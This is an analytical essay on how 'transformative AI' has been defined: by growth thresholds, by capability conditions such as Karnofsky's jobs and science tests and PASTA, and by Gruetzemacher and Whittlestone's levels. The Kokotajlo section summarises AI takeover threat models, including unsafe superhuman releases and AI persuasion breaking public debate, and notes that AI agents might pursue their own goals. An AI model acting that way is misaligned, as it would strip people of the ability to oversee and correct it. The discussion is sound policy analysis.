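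A tenfold acceleration is a fairly low reading of the same history. If Cotra had compared growth before 1700 with growth today, she would have found a thirtyfold acceleration. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, a later popular account by Hanson, put industrial growth at about sixty times the farming rate. It also matters whether growth rates are compared by ratio or by difference. Rises from 0.1% to 1% and from 3% to 30% are both tenfold, but the first is 0.9 percentage points and the second is 27, thirty times as many. A ratio seems the better choice, since people in 1700 might have found 1% growth as strange as people now would find 30%, but the historical data don't require that choice.

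A growth threshold also needs a minimum duration. If a disaster halved world output and the survivors rebuilt at 30% a year, output would recover in under three years. Growth would have passed the threshold without any lasting change. But the minimum need not be very long. Ten years of 30% growth would multiply output nearly fourteenfold, slightly more than the rise in average income worldwide between 1820 and 2016.

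Measuring the change by economic growth lets us compare the views of economists and AI forecasters directly. Cotra's draft gave about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and about 80% by 2100. Davidson compared this with a survey in which every economic expert thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. Their average forecast was 2.1%, and the distribution of their answers suggested a chance of explosive growth far below 1%. He doubted that they had considered explosive growth, since the survey showed them data only from 1900 to 2000 and never asked about extreme outcomes.

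Davidson's own view depends on which period of history is used to extrapolate. Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for about 150 years, which suggests that growth will continue at that rate. But over the past 10,000 years, world growth has sped up. It took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%, so a naive extrapolation reaches 30% within a few decades.

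He explains both patterns with a feedback loop, in which more ideas raise output, more output feeds more people, and more people have more ideas. Around 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer, which broke the loop. If AI systems could do the work of people, including research, more output would pay for more AI systems and the loop would start again. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was plausible too.

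### The lower threshold of 2025

Economists have since taken up the term with a different threshold. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets out nine large questions for the profession. It reportedly defines transformative AI as AI that causes a sustained rise in total factor productivity growth, to at least three to five times its historical average.

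Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a factory doubles its staff and machines and makes twice as much, its productivity has not changed. If it makes more with the same staff and machines, its productivity has risen. A standard way to write this is:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, α is capital's share of income, and A is total factor productivity. Cotra and Davidson set their thresholds for Y, while the 2025 threshold applies to A.

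If the historical average is about 1% a year, the threshold is 3% to 5%, at which productivity would double every 14 to 23 years. Output would grow faster than productivity, because a more productive economy also saves and invests more. In the textbook case where capital catches up fully, output per worker grows at productivity's growth rate divided by (1 − α), where α is capital's share of income. If α is one third, output per worker grows by about 4.5% to 7.5% a year.

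| Threshold | What it applies to | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent average (Davidson) | World output | about 3% | about 23 years |
| Cotra, as Davidson gives it | World output | 20–30% | 3.8 to 2.6 years |
| Explosive growth (Davidson) | World output | over 30% | under 2.6 years |
| Definition of 2025, if the average is 1% | Total factor productivity | 3–5% | 23 to 14 years |
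| The same, with capital catching up | Output per worker | about 4.5–7.5% | about 16 to 10 years |

Even with another percentage point for population growth, world output would grow by less than 9% a year. In the same textbook model, Cotra's 20% to 30% growth would require productivity to grow by roughly 12% to 18% a year, or 12 to 18 times the assumed average. An economy could therefore be well past the 2025 threshold and still fall far short of Cotra's. If AI can replace workers, the textbook model may stop applying, because capital would no longer run short of labour. The same productivity growth could then make output grow much faster.

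Growth at the lower threshold would still be a very large change. At 4.5% to 7.5% a year, output per worker would take about 35 to 57 years to rise by as much as average income did between 1820 and 2016. But a reader who hears that economists expect "transformative AI" may picture an economy that doubles every three years, when the economists mean one that doubles every ten or fifteen. It is harder to say whether industrial Britain would have passed any of these thresholds.

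The phrase "historical average" is also ambiguous, since averages differ between countries and periods. Productivity may not even grow by a steady percentage. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive*, find that across many countries and periods it rises by a roughly constant amount instead. If productivity starts at 100 and gains one unit a year, it grows by 1% in the first year but only 0.5% a year by the time it reaches 200. Growth over that century averages about 0.7% a year. Three times that average is more than four times the rate at the end of it, so the threshold would be harder to reach than it looks.

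### How good the old data are

Comparison with the two revolutions requires growth figures from before 1800, and these are poor. For his hunting mode, Hanson had only two population estimates from before 10,000 BCE, about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BCE. Those two figures alone imply a doubling every 221,000 years, almost exactly what his fitted curves give. The curves therefore add hardly anything to two uncertain estimates, and they cannot show whether growth in between was steady.

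Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, reviewed the evidence that growth sped up in proportion to the size of the world economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century, as the economist Michael Kremer had argued in 1993. Garfinkel traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also examined archaeological data that he believed economists had not used before. He concluded that growth certainly rose around the industrial revolution, but that there was almost no evidence this was part of an older trend, and that a one-off change fitted the data at least as well.

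Using several datasets does not help much, because they share sources. According to the research note for *What We Owe the Future*, Angus Maddison drew heavily on a historical atlas by McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500. Kremer and De Long used the same atlas.

Roodman had meanwhile developed the smooth alternative to Hanson's jumps. In his model the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

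growth rate = s × Y^B

Growth is steady if B is zero, and speeds up as the economy gets larger if B is above zero. Roodman estimated B at 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BCE, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46% and makes the next doubling about 32% shorter. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes under 14, the one after that takes about 9, and an infinite number of doublings takes about 63 years in total. Roodman's curve therefore reaches infinity, with 2047 as the median year. He considers this physically impossible, but takes it as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

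On a chart scaled to suit this model, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as "gentle undulations" around a straight line. If the model is right, growth was always speeding up and the two revolutions are names people gave to stretches of the curve, so "another industrial revolution" is a less natural unit of change than it sounds.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defended smooth acceleration in a reply to Garfinkel. He thought that people take the three-mode account seriously mainly because they already believe in two revolutions, and that a model with more adjustable numbers ought to fit better. He added that the three-mode account fits the data after 1500 badly, and that only those data are reliable. But he accepted Garfinkel's main point about the centuries before 1500. Growth between the years 1 and 1500 looks faster than growth in the preceding ten thousand years, but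 that could change if the population estimate for the year 1 were wrong by a factor of 1.5. Such an error would alter yearly growth over those fifteen centuries by about 0.03 percentage points, which is more than a third of Hanson's farming rate.

Roodman conceded more in his reply, accepting that growth may well have sped up in distinct episodes, since his model, when fitted only to data up to 1700, gave a chance of about one in ten to output as high as that of 1820. He pointed out, though, that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, and that any value above zero still means acceleration. He also doubted that believing in episodes should make a future jump seem less likely, since Hanson had started from episodes and predicted an economy that doubles within weeks. Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, called the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with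 accelerating growth.

Garfinkel's doubts weaken forecasts more than definitions. Present-day growth of about 3% a year is well measured, so a threshold of 30% would mean the same thing even if every figure before 1800 were wrong. Such errors would, however, weaken the claim that a change of this kind equals the industrial revolution in size. The agricultural revolution would be even harder to compare, because its growth rates come almost entirely from guesses about population.

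### Decisive events before the growth

Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies risks from AI, objects to growth as a measure for a different reason. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he argued that the most important moment is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce those risks. Growth in world output might speed up only years later.

Kokotajlo argues that faster economic growth and the point of no return would both be effects of AI's abilities, but each would follow from a different set of abilities after a different delay. Unless the two sets and the two delays are closely related, there is no reason to expect the events together. Kokotajlo also gives reasons to think that growth might come second. To speed up the world economy, companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors, and machines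 have to be cheaper than the workers they replace. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run could not speed up the economy, but it might be able to guide a political faction to power. Governments might also keep their best AI for themselves, so that it hardly affects output.

His historical example is the European conquest of much of the world. Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico. By 1700, European states ruled most of the Americas and controlled the oceans, and it was already fairly clear that their institutions and values would spread furthest. Yet by Roodman's figures, world output was still growing much as it had since antiquity. A growth threshold would therefore have missed the conquests, even though they were decisive for the people they subjected.

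A commenter on the essay disputed the timing, noting that the world's population was growing by about 0.18% a year around 1700, double the earlier rate of 0.09%, which suggests that growth had already begun to rise. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, but thought most of his argument held for those countries too. Population is also an imperfect measure of output, so the exchange does not settle when growth accelerated.

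A more general reply is that every measure is imperfect and output is at least concrete. Kokotajlo answers that an imprecise definition of the right thing is better than a precise definition of something else. He suggests that the market value of leading AI companies might give earlier warning. Another critic could say that AI has many more ways to be useful than to seize power, so some growth should appear first. He responds that speeding up the world economy might require automating something like 30% of human tasks, and that by then AI might already have at least one dangerous ability. He concludes that growth is too loosely connected to the danger to rely on, but does not claim to have shown that growth will come second.

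This argument seems right about growth as a warning sign. It is a weaker objection to using growth to measure the size of a change, because a historian can measure that long after the change became unavoidable. The Industrial Revolution would be just as large if somebody proved that its course was settled by 1700. But the argument does apply to the definition when a takeover is never followed by fast growth, since a regime that gained permanent control and preferred slow growth would never pass any of the thresholds.

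### What output leaves out

All of these thresholds count only accelerations in growth, so a threshold of 30% excludes even a catastrophe large enough to meet Muehlhauser's definition. A writer could add a threshold for falls in output, but it would have to exclude temporary falls, since a country can lose much of its output in a war and recover within a generation.

GDP can also miss beneficial changes. National accounts value goods by their prices, so a free service adds little however much people rely on it. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise a study by Coyle and Poquiz, who find that GDP misses much of what AI might change, including free digital goods and better personalised services.

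Growth may also stay slow because something other than technology holds it back. Agrawal and colleagues report the economist Ben Jones's argument that even with unlimited machine intelligence, progress would have to wait for physical experiments, official approval and people willing to adopt the results. An online post, *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, mentions the related view that governments will keep AI from producing innovations in areas such as housing and medicine. Very capable AI might then exist without making everyone rich.

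Cotra's definition, as Kokotajlo quotes it, assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable, so software that is adopted slowly could still meet the test of a tenfold acceleration. But nobody can observe how fast the economy would have grown under that assumption, so the definition loses some of the ease of checking that made a growth rate attractive. The assumption also makes the definition depend largely on what the software can do.

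The loss of freedom is harder to capture with a growth measure, because it would not show up in output even after allowing for prices or slow adoption. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' agenda lists economic growth as one of nine questions, along with others such as decision-making power, safety risks and human well-being. If AI moved most important decisions from elected governments to a few companies while productivity kept growing by 1% a year, the change would fall within their agenda but would not meet their reported threshold for being transformative.

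## Defining it by what a technology can do

Cotra's assumption about adoption shifts the focus from what software has done to what it could do. Some definitions go further and use capabilities alone. Engineers can test a machine's capabilities when they build it, but historians might need decades to confirm that a change matched the industrial revolution. That is too late for anyone who has to fund research or write laws in the meantime.

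Karnofsky tried to deal with this in 2016 by adding a longer definition of transformative AI to his short one, which compares the AI's effects with those of the two revolutions. He hoped the longer definition would help people imagine how they might judge, at a given date, whether transformative AI had arrived. AI qualifies under it by meeting at least one of three conditions, which concern science, jobs, and technology built around AI.

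### The three conditions

AI meets the science condition if it could do everything human scientists would need to do, without human help, to develop another technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of a transition comparable to the two revolutions. Karnofsky required the ability to work alone because it clearly separates these systems from the AI of 2016. People might still work with the systems and make faster progress than the systems could by themselves.

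The jobs condition covers AI that could do the tasks involved in most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, or in the work that earns more than half of the world's wages. It must do them without help and for about what it would cost to employ people.

The last condition covers any technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

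Two of these conditions still depend on the comparison that the longer definition was meant to clarify. Suppose a laboratory's AI designs a new kind of power station with no human help. Engineers could confirm that the design works, but to decide whether the AI meets the science condition, they would also need to know whether cheap energy went on to change the world as much as farming did, and whether people gave the power station most of the credit. Autonomous weapons raise the same difficulty. Only the jobs condition doesn't refer to the two revolutions, so it is the only one that anybody could check without waiting to see how much the world changed.

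The date in the definition fixes the list of tasks. Without it, any task that machines took over would drop out of the world's jobs, leaving only jobs that machines could not yet do. AI could then replace most human work, one part at a time, without ever reaching the threshold.

Counting jobs can also give a very different answer from counting wages. Imagine a world of 100 workers in which 20 earn $50,000 a year and 80 earn $5,000. Total wages are $1.4 million. AI that could do only the higher-paid work would cover 20% of jobs but 71% of wages, while AI that could do only the lower-paid work would cover 80% of jobs but 29% of wages. Either would qualify. A program that controlled no robots, and so could not harvest rice or lay bricks, might therefore qualify by doing well-paid office work.

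The limit on cost excludes some very capable machines. A system that could do any job but cost a hundred times a worker's pay would not meet the jobs condition until it became cheaper.

Karnofsky thought that AI able to do this much work would probably be enough for a major economic transformation. He also expected it to far surpass people in some areas, which would make it likely to meet one of the other conditions. Someone could reject both predictions and still agree that a given system had met this condition.

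### Where the two definitions disagree

Karnofsky wrote that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other. It is easy to construct a case each way.

Suppose a company builds AI that can do the work that accounted for 60% of wages in 2016, more cheaply than people can. Voters are alarmed, every large country bans its use outside laboratories, and the bans hold. The AI is transformative under the longer definition because it meets the jobs condition, but not under the short one, because nothing like the industrial revolution has happened.

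Suppose that AI gets very good at reading the biology literature and proposing experiments, while people still choose the questions and run the laboratories. With its help, biologists learn to prevent most diseases of old age within twenty years, and human life changes as much as it did after 1800. This AI has precipitated a transition, but it fails all three conditions: it cannot do all of a scientist's work, it cannot do most jobs, and the technology behind the change is medicine.

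Karnofsky considered cases like the ban unlikely, since he expected anything that met the longer definition to meet the short one too. The biology case is harder to dismiss, because one of his own examples of transformative AI was a system that sped up some highly important areas of science but was limited in others. Partial automation of research will also presumably come before full automation, so a transition could begin before any system met the science condition.

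### The forecast of 2016

For his forecast of at least a 10% chance within twenty years, Karnofsky used the longer definition where he needed more detail. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also produce an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that the estimate would be at least 1%.

Of the expert surveys he had found, one seemed the most useful. For a 2014 paper, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had asked leading AI researchers when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The researchers gave this a 10% chance of happening by 2024 (the median answer) or 2034 (the mean). Both dates fell within his twenty-year period, but he gave the survey little weight because he suspected that most of the researchers had answered without much thought.

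Karnofsky relied more on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were listing the main kinds of reasoning that AI still lacked. The list did not seem very long, and nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error. He disclosed that the three were his friends, early in their careers and not a representative sample. Amodei now runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the systems in question. Karnofsky did not expect the case to convince many outsiders, because it rested on undocumented conversations.

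For comparison, he gave meat grown from stem cells a chance of 5% or less of competing with ordinary meat over the same twenty years, so his 10% was not just a default figure for any surprising technology.

### Possible, inevitable or visible

The twenty years end in 2036, and people could still disagree then about whether the forecast had come true. AI might "precipitate" a transition by making it possible, making it inevitable, or bringing it about, and these could happen decades apart.

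The industrial revolution shows how far apart in time these readings can be. Steam engines were pumping water out of British mines in the 1710s. The revolution's worldwide effects may have become inevitable about a century later. World average income grew by less than 1% a year until 1870. A prediction made in 1800 that steam power would precipitate a great transition by 1820 might count as right on two of these readings and would be wrong on the third.

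Open Philanthropy dated transformative AI from the point when its impact becomes nearly inevitable. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) restated the forecast as a chance of at least 10% by 2036. He explained in a footnote that the organisation did not necessarily expect an impact the size of the industrial revolution by that date, but saw a decent chance that developments in AI would have more or less "locked in" such an impact within a few decades. He compared this with 1810, when the eventual effects of industry may already have been all but guaranteed, though most were still to come.

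Kokotajlo's "point of no return" for reducing the risks from AI also comes before the visible effects. *The date of AI Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three ways of reaching it. A superhuman system might be close to release while nobody knows how to make it safe and rivals are about to build their own. Narrower systems might spread through the economy faster than safety research advances, with too much money and political support behind them for anyone to change course. Or AI might become so good at persuasion that public debate breaks down into hostile camps.

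A change is "locked in" when its size is certain, whether it is good or bad, while the point of no return is when people lose the power to make it go better. Either could come first. Even if the spread of industry was certain by 1810, people could still do a great deal to shape industrial society, since Parliament had yet to pass the main laws against child labour in factories or abolish slavery in most of the empire. In Kokotajlo's persuasion case, people might lose the ability to respond to later dangers before anyone had built AI that could do most jobs, and before a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution was certain.

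Neither moment would be easy to recognise. Knowing that a change has become inevitable means knowing that nothing people might still do would stop it, and nobody in 1810 could have known that about industry. People might also lose their influence gradually, so there would be no single moment to recognise. Both ideas are useful for thinking about when to act, but they are much harder to check than capabilities, which were attractive because they are easy to check.

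A conditional definition avoids part of this problem. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, quotes one from the research organisation Epoch, which covers AI that would cause a change comparable to the industrial revolution "if deployed widely". The ban on cheap AI workers makes no difference under this definition, because it covers what they would do if people used them. But forecasters still have to predict those effects. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone similarly count AI with the "potential" to cause a very broad and lasting change.

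Convergence Analysis treats the creation of transformative AI, its deployment and the transformation of society as separate events, and thinks the delays between them could be short. It cites ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release. This is weak evidence about the rest of the economy, since reorganising a hospital, for example, takes years longer than opening an account. Convergence Analysis also points out that adoption may matter less if the AI consists of agents pursuing their own goals, because they might not wait for people to adopt them.

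*My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten. Regulation could lengthen the gap, and AI that is good at organising its own adoption could shorten it.

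The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the search for a capability threshold because of the delay. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they think artificial general intelligence is neither a clear milestone nor one that anyone can act on, and they expect AI's effects to depend on slow diffusion rather than a sudden breakthrough. If they are right, a system could meet the jobs condition years before ordinary life changes much. The condition would then be a poor measure of change, though it could still be a useful warning for anyone who needs those years to prepare.

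### Automated science as a substitute

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky proposed a narrower target called PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA is AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It could be one system or many specialised ones, with some writing papers, some designing experiments and others checking the results.

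PASTA resembles the science condition, but it does not require a later generation to credit some invention with changing the world. A system qualifies based only on what it can do. Karnofsky argued separately that such a system would transform the world. He wrote that computers currently help with innovation, but the number of human minds limits progress. PASTA systems could copy themselves and look for cheaper ways to make more copies, which would restart the feedback loop that Davidson described, with AI systems in place of people.

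The word "all" is essential to this argument. Suppose AI does a share p of the work in each research project instantly, and people do the rest at their old speed. If no steps can overlap, research becomes faster by a factor of:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p)

When AI does 90% of the work, research goes ten times as fast, and at 99% it goes a hundred times as fast. The remaining human work limits the speed, however good the AI is at its share. Only full automation removes that limit, and even then experiments take time and materials.

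A weakness of PASTA is that its definition does not specify how much faster science has to become. Researchers already leave calculations and simulations to computers, and a scientist from 1900 who saw this might think that most scientific work had been automated. If machines take over the rest just as gradually, science could become fully automated without a sudden break in economic growth. The feedback loop is a reason to doubt this, but the definition does not rule it out.

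### What "AGI" now means

Karnofsky introduced PASTA partly to avoid what he called the "unnecessary baggage" of debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI). He thought something narrower than AGI could be enough to make this the most important century in history. A more recent objection to the term "AGI" is that people who use it no longer mean the same thing.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, made this case in 2026. She asks whether AGI must match people or exceed them, and whether it must do so at every task or only at mental ones. OpenAI has defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it as a system that can efficiently learn skills its training data did not cover. An older definition, by Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, includes having thoughts, worries and feelings of one's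 own.

The differences between definitions of AGI mattered less when every AI system was narrow and AGI meant something far more general. Toner compares the concept to a cloud, which looks like a single point from far away. Machines have since become excellent at some things while remaining poor at others. Had they improved evenly, they might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Toner notes that some serious people have claimed AGI already exists, while others still put it a decade or more away.

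Toner recommends naming the milestone one expects to matter and explaining why. For example, fully automated AI research might lead to very rapid improvement, and AI that no longer needed people to supply energy or chips could operate without them. For people who expect a radical change in the world, she suggests naming vivid outcomes, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. This again defines the technology by its effects, but these are easier to recognise than effects "comparable to the industrial revolution".

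Other substitutes are more specific about the work involved. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, describes Cotra's "virtual professional", a program that can do most remote jobs. It also describes a scale by Richard Ngo that replaces the disputed yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a ranking by how long its tasks would take a person. A "one-second AGI" can do most things a person could do in a second, such as recognising an object in a picture, and a "one-month AGI" can manage projects that take a month.

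But "can do" is ambiguous. A commenter on *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, a LessWrong post responding to Toner, asked when human beings became able to design a rocket to the Moon. The obvious answer is the 1960s, but one could also say the Stone Age, since people then had much the same brains and lacked only the right surroundings. Or one could say that humans still can't, because no single person alone in a room with a notepad could produce a working design. Similarly, an AI model may fail at a job alone but succeed with good tools, records of earlier work and other models to check it. Karnofsky's "unaided by humans" excludes human help but leaves open how much of the surrounding equipment counts as part of the AI.

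### AI systems in late 2026

By late 2026, about halfway through Karnofsky's twenty years, AI was doing a substantial part of AI research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", based on its own measurements. The term refers to a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

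METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarizes METR's report of 5 November. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) puts the share at about 80%. Human researchers remained in control, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

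Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and its baseline differs from the one used for the 1.9 figure. Still, one would expect such a gap if faster work on some tasks left other parts of the process as bottlenecks.

This evidence falls short of the science condition, which requires AI to do all the necessary work without help. It also comes from AI research, while the condition is about developing some other technology. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that in 2024 models could reproduce about 20% of the published results in one benchmark by rerunning the code and data behind each paper, and that fifteen months later they could reproduce nearly all of them. Anthropic describes this ability as a prerequisite for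 original research, so it falls far short of the ability to develop a new source of energy.

The jobs condition is harder to assess because available measurements cover particular tasks and occupations rather than world employment. In its January 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic estimated how much of each occupation its model Claude could perform, accounting for Claude's success rate and each task's importance to the job. Claude could do large parts of some jobs, including data entry and database design. It succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer.

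In *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd judged AI to be an expert at coding tasks lasting several hours, but worse than almost everyone at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) also lists running a business among the things AI still struggles with. Some of these assessments are older than the models METR studied, so the weaknesses may have shrunk.

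On this evidence, current systems have probably not met the jobs condition, especially if one counts jobs rather than wages, since so much of the world's work is physical. The answer is more open to dispute if one counts wages. Someone who thinks the models mainly lack good tools and access will put them closer to the threshold than someone who thinks they cannot yet handle long projects. A direct test would sample jobs that existed in 2016, weight them by pay, and have the models do each whole job for several months on a budget no larger than the worker's wage.

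## Dividing "transformative" into levels

The definitions so far each set a single threshold and call every change above it transformative. Ross Gruetzemacher of Auburn University and Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge thought one threshold was not enough, because people were already using the word for changes of very different sizes.

*Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compared four definitions of transformative AI. Karnofsky's was one of two that referred to the industrial revolution. Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, had written of "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", which leaves the reader to decide what counts as radical. Gruetzemacher had earlier used the amount of economically useful work that AI could take over, but the pair now considered this measure only a lower bound. Meanwhile, business writers were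 comparing AI with electricity, and others said AI was already transforming society.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone kept the word and attached levels to it. They proposed two levels in 2019 and three in a later revision. At a minimum, every level requires the change to be practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available. Nuclear weapons meet this requirement because nobody can make the world forget how to build them. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone don't dismiss racial and gender bias in AI systems, but they leave it out because they think people have made enough progress against such biases to show that they are reversible.

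Changes that meet the requirement can differ in breadth (how many aspects of life they affect) and extremity (how large they are for the period in which they happen). The three levels combine these two dimensions.

| Level | What the technology could cause | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
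| Transformative | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Change as broad as that, and extreme enough to alter measures of progress and well-being radically, or to reverse trends once thought irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

The clause about reversing trends makes sense in a scheme built on irreversibility if "practically irreversible" always refers to the means people have at the time. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone have in mind things like the economic inequalities left by colonialism, which may seem permanent until a much more powerful technology arrives.

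They also had a practical reason for separating the levels. They thought discussion of AI focused on its immediate effects or on human-level machines, and neglected changes as large as those electricity brought. Many researchers considered radical change centuries away or impossible, but these researchers could still discuss the middle level.

Separate levels also raise the question of whether smaller changes give warning of larger ones. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that the domestication of plants at least began the agricultural revolution, and that steam power at least began the industrial one, so someone watching those technologies might have had some warning. Nuclear weapons, however, did not lead directly to broader change. If AI could cause radical change without first causing smaller changes, people would have to prepare for it without that warning.

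### Classifying the internal combustion engine

The internal combustion engine, which drives most cars, lorries and tractors, meets the minimum requirement of irreversibility. Even if electric motors replace it, people will still live miles from their work and farmers will still plough without horses. A government that wanted the horse-drawn economy back would have to rebuild its cities and find another way to feed them.

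The engine also passes the test of breadth, since it changed farming, trade, war and where people live, and made powered flight practical. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that a key sign of the middle level is a rise in productivity across the economy, and motor transport lowered costs for almost every business that moves goods. The engine is therefore at least transformative in their sense.

Whether the engine was also radically transformative depends on how extreme its effects were. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone judge that individual technologies such as electricity and the internet changed measures of well-being less drastically than the industrial revolution did. On Muehlhauser's chart, the lines had mostly turned upward by about 1880, before cars were common, which supports putting the engine in the middle level too. But average income worldwide grew fastest in the decades when cars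 and lorries were spreading, and nobody can say how much of that growth the engine caused.

The answer also depends on what counts as one technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use Robert Ayres's list of five technological transformations since 1770, which groups the engine with steel, electric light, telephones and motors in a single wave from 1860 to 1900. That wave is much more plausibly radical than the engine alone. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge that there is no clear evidence that any single technology has ever caused radical change by itself. They suggest that AI could be an exception because it is less a single technology than a method that produces many.

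### The cost to the plain word

Under this scheme, "transformative" without an adverb means a change on the scale of electricity, one level below what Karnofsky meant by the word. His meaning corresponds to "radically transformative."

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that, by some date, AI will change the world at least as much as electricity did, and a 10% chance that it will match the industrial revolution. If she is asked for the probability of transformative AI, she should answer 10% under Karnofsky's definition and 60% under the middle level. Both answers reflect the same beliefs, but someone who saw the two numbers without the definitions might conclude that she had changed her mind.

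Having two definitions of "transformative" does limited damage because the levels are nested. Nearly anything that qualifies under Karnofsky's definition also qualifies under the new one, so a forecast made with his definition can serve as a rough minimum for the new one. But a change can qualify under the new definition without qualifying under his, and a reader who mistakes a forecast of change on the scale of electricity for one of another industrial revolution will be badly misled. The new levels reduce ambiguity only among people who have agreed to use them, and Karnofsky's definition was already established among the funders and researchers most likely to read about them.

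### Where breadth and extremity separate

The levels can combine breadth and extremity on a single scale only if broader changes are also more extreme. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say in a footnote that the two often go together, though there may be exceptions, and that they focus on cases where they do for pragmatic reasons.

One of the exceptions is their own example of the lowest level, nuclear weapons. In the 2019 version, they wrote that nuclear weapons changed conflict between great powers in a "relatively sudden and extreme manner", though with less general effects than electricity. The radical level requires breadth as well as extremity, so a narrow change stays at the lowest level however extreme it is. If a technology altered only warfare, but made the next world war unsurvivable, the label "narrowly transformative" would understate how much it mattered.

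Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also changed their own classification of nuclear power. In 2019 they listed it beside electricity as a general purpose technology, but in the revision they contrasted the two because nuclear power had mainly affected a few areas such as infrastructure and the military. The later judgment seems better, but the history of nuclear power had not changed in the meantime. If they can move one of their main examples down a level, other users of the scheme will surely disagree about technologies that nobody has built yet.

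The QWERTY keyboard presents the opposite problem. Its layout, patented in 1878, is still used on most keyboards, although Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone report a common view that other arrangements would be better. Everyone learns it because everyone else uses it, so it is very unlikely to change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give it as an example of lock-in that is benign "but perhaps still important". It clearly passes the test of irreversibility, but the world would hardly be different if typists had settled on another layout.

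One could exclude the keyboard by requiring that the change affect an important domain. The 2019 definition included the word "important", but the revised definition of the narrow level requires only a specific domain or sector. The 2019 version also had a third dimension, fundamentality, the degree to which a change affects the basic ways people live, work and organise themselves. The keyboard would have scored very low on fundamentality, but the revision has only breadth and extremity. Restoring fundamentality would help, although people would then have to agree on what is basic.

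All three levels also depend on a technology's potential. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone chose this criterion because nobody can be certain in advance how an AI system will affect society. However, they classify their historical examples by what actually happened. Nuclear weapons have so far mainly affected war and diplomacy, but they could destroy much of civilisation. They might belong at the top level if they were classified by potential, as an AI system would be.

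AI examples can also move between levels. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place drone swarms and AI surveillance at the narrow level, but concede that drones might lead to an unprecedented war between great powers and surveillance to lasting authoritarian rule. The definition uses the word "potential" without specifying a probability, so it's unclear how likely such an outcome must be before it counts. A forecaster could fix this by setting a threshold, such as calling a technology radical only if it has at least a 10% chance of causing radical change.

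### The Technological Richter Scale

The American statistician Nate Silver proposed the ten-level Technological Richter Scale, named after the earthquake scale, in his book *On the Edge* (2024). Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Silver's definition at length in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, then disputes parts of it.

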